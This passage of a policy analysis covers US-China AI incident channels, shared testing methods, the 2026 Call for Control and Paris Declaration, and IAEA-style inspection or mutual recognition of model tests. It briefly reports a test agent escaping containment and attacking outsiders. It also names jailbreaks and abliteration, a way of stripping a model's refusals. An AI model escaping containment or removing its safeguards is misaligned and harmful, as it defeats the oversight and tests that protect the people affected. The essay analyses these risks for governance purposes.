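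Chinese companies have to assess the safety of their public chatbots and register them with the CAC. These assessments mostly cover what a chatbot says, including about politics. Lee and Hedlin report that the CAC has more recently called for safety testing, monitoring of models' behaviour and protection against loss of control. The CAC and the NDRC have also sent officials to AI companies to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

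China has no single government testing body like AISI. Since 2025 a group of universities and research institutes has represented the country abroad as the China AI Safety and Development Association. Lee and Hedlin say that many of the most skilled experts work in private institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or read its internal logs. An American warning could therefore reach an official with authority but little technical knowledge, while the experts who understood it would have no right to investigate. Lee and Hedlin propose that the CAC set reporting rules while technical bodies develop and approve tests. That division makes sense, though China would still have to choose one office to answer messages sent through the channel.

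Open-weight models make the facts of an incident harder to establish. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If someone used one of these models to attack an American hospital, the developer might have no logs to search, and the attacker could be in any country. The Chinese company Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, are preparing a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red groups before release. Developers could publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages with access for vetted researchers, and hold red ones back until a review was complete. The scheme would help with future models but would not affect those already published.

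### Which testing methods are safe to share?

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was less than two months after the White House request to keep new models from AISI. The two positions are compatible because a country can explain how to test a model without handing one over, though some testing methods are dangerous to share.

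| What one side could share | How it helps both | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| How to keep agents inside a test environment | Fewer agents escape and attack outsiders | Little, unless it reveals gaps in a particular system |
| How to record settings and check for faulty tasks | Results are easier to compare | Almost nothing, because much of this is public |
| How to draw out a model's hidden abilities | Testers underestimate models less often | Techniques that also make a model more useful to an attacker |
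| Working jailbreaks | Developers can repair their safeguards | A way past the safeguards of any model not yet repaired |
| Secret questions about weapons or hacking | Both can run the same test | What a state knows and fears, and how to train a model to pass |
| Scores of unreleased models | Each gets early warning of new dangers | How far ahead a company is, and which models are worth stealing |

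Containment is the best topic to start with. If a Chinese test went wrong as AISI's did in July, the model being tested could attack Americans. If American testers explain to their Chinese counterparts how to block connections and monitor a run, the United States is safer, and China learns little it could use in an attack.

The two countries could then test the same open-weight model with public questions and compare their logs. Members of the international network, which does not include China, did this in 2024. Chinese testers might be suspicious at first, because CAISI has published an unflattering comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Using one model from each country would make the exercise fairer.

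Secure enclaves would be less useful here, because China is unlikely to trust an American chip with its secret questions.

### The case for warning a rival, and the case against

A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that a country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This could happen because an agent that breaks into a computer leaves much the same traces as a human hacker. If the victim runs a power grid, its government may have to decide within hours whether to retaliate. A warning that an agent has escaped, with instructions for blocking it, could keep the government from retaliating by mistake. The scholar considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as scenario exercises and exchanges on testing.

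One argument against an incident channel is that a warning could erode American companies' technological lead by showing China what an unreleased model can do. Bessent told CNBC that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A warning could also reveal that a company had lost control of its agents, and a state could use the channel to pass off its own hacking as an accident.

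Either government might also stop answering during a quarrel. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The US tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance".

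The objection about false excuses is the least persuasive, because a government can already blame a rogue agent without a channel. If it has to make that claim in a signed message with technical details, the victim can check them against its own records. The danger of revealing too much is more serious, but it depends on where the incident happened. If an American agent has broken into a Chinese computer, China already has much of the evidence and would learn little more from a warning than that the attack was unintended. If an agent escapes but stays inside an American company, a warning would reveal much more to China while doing little to protect it.

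The two governments would therefore do better to start with incidents that reach the other country's systems or could look like an attack on them. They could open a channel for these incidents without first agreeing on chips, test results or how fast AI should advance.

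## The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration: plans for a common arrangement

The United States and China would share news of incidents through their planned channel, but each would handle testing itself. In autumn 2026 other governments tried to agree on a broader arrangement. On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in New York. On 9 November governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security at a remote meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France convened. Both are non-binding texts that support independent evaluation and incident reporting. Neither the United States nor China signed either one.

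### Who signed

Press reports disagree about the signatories, so the official texts are the safest source. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders. Two of them are Finnish and one, Ursula von der Leyen, heads the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries and the Commission. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) incorrectly reports 22 countries. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were on the list at the launch. Britain and France were not, though the text remained open to other leaders.

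The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Libnanews (2026), which relied on the French presidency's announcement, counts only seven.

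Support is uneven among the governments that already test models together. Of the ten members of their network, NAAIMES, five backed the Call (Australia, Canada, the EU through the Commission, Kenya and Singapore) and four signed the Paris Declaration (Britain, Canada, France and Japan). Only Canada did both, and South Korea and the United States did neither. Among the companies that signed, Anthropic and OpenAI matter most because they build some of the most capable closed models. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

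In 2023 the United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the EU, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). But that declaration mainly recorded a shared view of the risks and a wish to study them together. The 2026 texts are more demanding and have fewer important signatories.

### The two texts compared

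| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies should make it mandatory in their safety protocols | No separate commitment; independent evaluation "across the model lifecycle" |
| Access for testers | "Sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers "support" independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Standards | Governments coordinate common standards | Governments, researchers and developers set up a common evaluation framework |
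| Publication | More transparency | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, in a public repository |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Early warning systems and better use of existing reporting arrangements |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers build ways to shut down models they control, including during training |
| Liability | Not mentioned | Governments recognise the need for clear laws on large-scale damage, including across borders |
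| New body | UN members explore an international institution | Signatories see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |

The Call's demand for mandatory testing is weaker than it sounds because it is addressed to companies, which can make testing mandatory under their own rules and change those rules later. The leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring testing, although the Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes them as urging "binding safety measures". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call also creates no agency and sets no capability thresholds. The Call's organisers deliberately did not ask for a pause in AI development.

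The Call's standard of "sufficient" access is useful to testers, though. If a tester needs a model without its safeguards to judge whether it can help with a biological weapon, access to the public version is not sufficient. The Call does not specify who decides what is sufficient, but testers could at least use the purpose of the test to argue for the access they need.

The developers in Paris made a much more cautious promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The commitment does not specify who judges what is appropriate, so in practice the developer will. Because support need only be consistent with existing practices, a developer that gives outsiders a week with a filtered model can keep doing so. The commitment also does not mention access,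 the length of a test or whether testing must happen before release.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with national authorities' safety standards, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This commitment is stronger, but it depends on a national authority having set or recognised such standards. The EU has the AI Act and its Code of Practice, but AISI is not a regulator.

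Neither text would clearly have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the Anthropic model it missed in September. Under the Call, Anthropic could have said that American testers were qualified and had sufficient access. Under the Paris text, it could have pointed to its existing arrangements with the US government. To solve Britain's problem, a text would have to entitle testers from more than one country to see a model, or at least the test results.

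### The repository and the warnings

The signatories' most concrete promise in Paris was to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Global News suggests that this would clarify the cryptic warnings companies issue about their own models. The repository would be more useful if every entry included its test settings, as the members of NAAIMES recommend.

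Each signatory presumably decides which of its own findings are sensitive, and a company could use that label to hide an embarrassing result. The repository would be more trustworthy if signatories had to list every evaluation they ran, even when they withheld the result, because readers could then see how many results were missing.

The Paris text covers the sharing of information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, whether between companies, between governments or between the two. This scope is broad enough that it could include the Australian Medicare breach, which was too minor for California's reporting law. But the obligation is weak, because the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information in good time. They set no deadline and did not require that a victim's government be told first. If OpenAI had signed the text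 before the breach, it could still have taken 29 days to tell Australia without clearly breaking its commitments.

The wording on open-weight models is similarly mild. Developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's refusals by finding and cancelling the internal signal that causes them. They do not commit to testing for it before publishing a model's weights.

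### Do voluntary commitments achieve anything?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris text, but that without "teeth", meaning regulators and people to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." According to Libnanews, the French presidency specified neither a timetable for carrying out the commitments nor penalties for ignoring them.

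Critics had made related complaints about the Call. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wants countries to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which also wants a halt to the most dangerous AI research, so a declaration was unlikely to satisfy him. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks the EU and the US could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

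Spielkamp is right that enforcement could start sooner. The Commission already has legal powers over frontier models, and authorities don't need a new treaty to investigate an agent that breaks into a website. But the AI Act largely doesn't cover testing before a model reaches the market, and hacking laws apply after the damage is done. Neither gives one country's testers a reason to trust another's results.

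There is also a reasonable case for starting with voluntary commitments. Companies can sign them directly, whereas a treaty binds states, which then have to pass laws at home. Governments can also learn which commitments work before writing them into law. In Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and California's SB 53 later required large developers to do so. AISI also got its access through voluntary agreements.

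Modest demands may also attract more countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, defended the Call as a practical way to "bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. But the United States did not sign even this mild text, which weakens his argument. If softer wording does not bring in the country with the leading companies, the signatories have weakened their demands for little gain.

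However, they do not need American consent for everything. *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* (reporter.gr), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, notes that the countries pushing hardest for global rules mostly use AI and do not host the leading companies. But these countries are also customers, and the Call's supporters, which include Germany, Canada, Australia and the Commission, could together make independent testing a condition of sale. A developer might resist one small country's demand but would find it harder to give up all those markets, at least for an ordinary commercial model.

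### What has followed

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched and urged member states to explore the proposed institution, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). That same day, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the loss of human control, WAM (2026) reports.

President Trump rejected the idea within days, telling the UN that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". China did not sign the Call but took a softer line. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework" soon, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the one on climate change. Countries would first agree on general aims and procedures and add specific duties later. That makes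 it easier to start, but countries are still arguing about their duties under the climate convention, which dates from 1992.

Britain moved closer to the group during the autumn. In September Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, urged Burnham to sign the Call and offer to broker an agreement with Washington on applying it. Jones thought the government was holding back partly because AISI depends on American models, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Britain then signed the Paris Declaration, which names the Call among the efforts it builds on. Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their international AI initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office.

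Britain leads the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. The Associated Press reports that on 30 November Burnham said he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their November 2027 summit. He proposed that humans should be able to control AI and step in, that developers should be transparent, and that independent experts should provide oversight. Accounts of his fourth principle differ. The Associated Press describes it as keeping the technology from "bad actors", but *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) describes it as maximising AI's benefits while managing its risks.

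The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either could block the compact or insist on wording as loose as the Paris promise on evaluation. Burnham himself said that waiting until November 2027 would take too long. Britain could use the year before then to get the repository running and agree on a common incident form with the Paris signatories, which would give the G20 something tested to adopt.

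### How nuclear inspectors work

The Call asks for a body that can set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers a UN body of that kind, but InfoCom reports that he told Politico he was leaving its form open so that doubts about the UN would not deter countries.

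The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors check these declarations by counting and weighing fuel, taking samples, and leaving cameras and seals in place between visits. Most countries have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit places where a country has declared no material, usually with 24 hours' notice.

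An AI inspectorate could borrow some of this. Developers would declare their most capable models, including those they use only internally, and inspectors would test some of them on site. The inspectors could also record a hash of each model's weights, which would work rather like a seal. If the company later changed the model, the hash would no longer match, and the inspectors would know their results might be out of date.

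The IAEA also has long experience of protecting other people's secrets. Its inspectors may not disclose industrial secrets they learn, and a country can object to a particular inspector. Under "managed access", the country may cover a sensitive display or restrict part of a site, provided the inspectors can still check what they came to check. An AI developer could similarly hide its training methods while letting inspectors measure what a model can do. The test questions would be harder to protect. Governments are unlikely to give an international staff their classified questions about nuclear weapons, so national testers would probably have to do that part of the testing themselves.

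When IAEA inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who informs the agency's board of 35 countries. The board can tell the country to correct the violation and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. This can take years. An undeclared Iranian enrichment site became public in August 2002, the board referred Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

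### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors look for a physical material that is hard to make. Enriching uranium takes large plants and special equipment, and inspectors can weigh the output. By contrast, someone can copy model weights onto a few disks without changing the original. Inspectors could count the large, expensive chips in a data centre, but they would learn how much computing power a company has and get only limited evidence of what its models can do.

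Capability thresholds are also harder to define than a quantity of uranium. Suppose states agreed to meet whenever a model completed AISI's simulated network attack. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would cross that threshold about 27% of the time if testers allowed it three attempts, and 65% of the time if they allowed ten (1 − 0.9^10). States would need to agree on the number of attempts and the token budget, and revise both as models improved. A developer that wanted to avoid a meeting would have an incentive to argue for fewer attempts.

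Nuclear inspections are also weakest in the countries that have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive inspections only in countries without them. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites. An AI inspectorate that worked the same way could require inspections in countries such as Kenya and Norway, but would depend on voluntary access in the United States and China, where the models of most concern are built and inspection is most needed.

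Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The Call contains a weak version of this bargain, since its signatories want every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. This offers little to the country leading in AI. According to The Irish Times, Trump explained his reluctance to work with China by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." American officials barred even allies from accessing two Anthropic models in June, and they would object more strongly to an inspectorate with Chinese staff.

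The referral process would not suit AI even if the United States were willing. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, so a dispute as long as Iran's would outlast several generations of models. The United States and China could also veto any Security Council action against their own companies.

### Accepting one another's tests

In June, at the G7 summit in Evian, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis and help nations cooperate, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). National institutes could do the tests and accept one another's results, an arrangement known as mutual recognition, so such a forum would not need its own inspectors.

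Governments already do this for chemicals. Under a 1981 agreement among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each participating country accepts safety test data from the others if the laboratory followed the agreed methods and standards of practice. National authorities inspect the laboratories, and experts from other countries check the authorities. The United States takes part, as do some countries outside the OECD, such as India and South Africa. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical.

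An AI version might work like this:

1. The institutes agree on test methods, records and minimum access, including a version of the model without safeguards where the risk calls for one.
2. Each institute shows that it can apply the methods by testing the same public model and letting other members read its logs.
3. One recognised institute tests a new model and sends the others a signed report, with the model's hash, the settings, the results and a list of anything withheld.
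4. The other governments accept the measurements and make their own decisions about the model.
5. A member with a specific doubt can ask for the logs or a repeat test, and the group can suspend an institute that does poor work.

If five institutes each tested a model for 20 business days, one after another, the developer would wait 20 weeks, compared with four for a single recognised test. Fewer people would handle the version without safeguards, and a country such as Kenya could get reliable results without hiring a hundred specialists. Because companies would not have to open their models to every government, the arrangement would also be a step towards Jones's suggestion of compulsory testing that does not undermine "competitive advantage between companies and nations".

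The main danger is that a lax or biased institute could pass a model for everyone. A home government may favour its own companies, and developers would prefer the most lenient tester. Repeat tests on a random sample of models would discourage both. Institutes could also split the work, with the home institute measuring dangerous capabilities and a foreign one testing the safeguards, so that no model's approval depended on one government's judgement alone.

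The arrangement would also need American test results. CAISI, which the Associated Press now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had orders not to publish its reports, and other governments cannot recognise results they are not allowed to see. The US could join without accepting an inspectorate by sending its partners a confidential report on each model. It would still see each model first and would not hand over weights. This would require less of Washington than the Call does, but more than Washington had agreed to by early December.

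Existing agreements on computer security suggest a sensible limit to mutual recognition. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, more than 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards, but only up to a fairly basic level of assurance. For more demanding certificates, governments rely on their own evaluators or on a few close partners. AI institutes could recognise ordinary safeguard and hacking tests from many countries, but share tests based on classified material only with allies that already have the security agreements to receive them.
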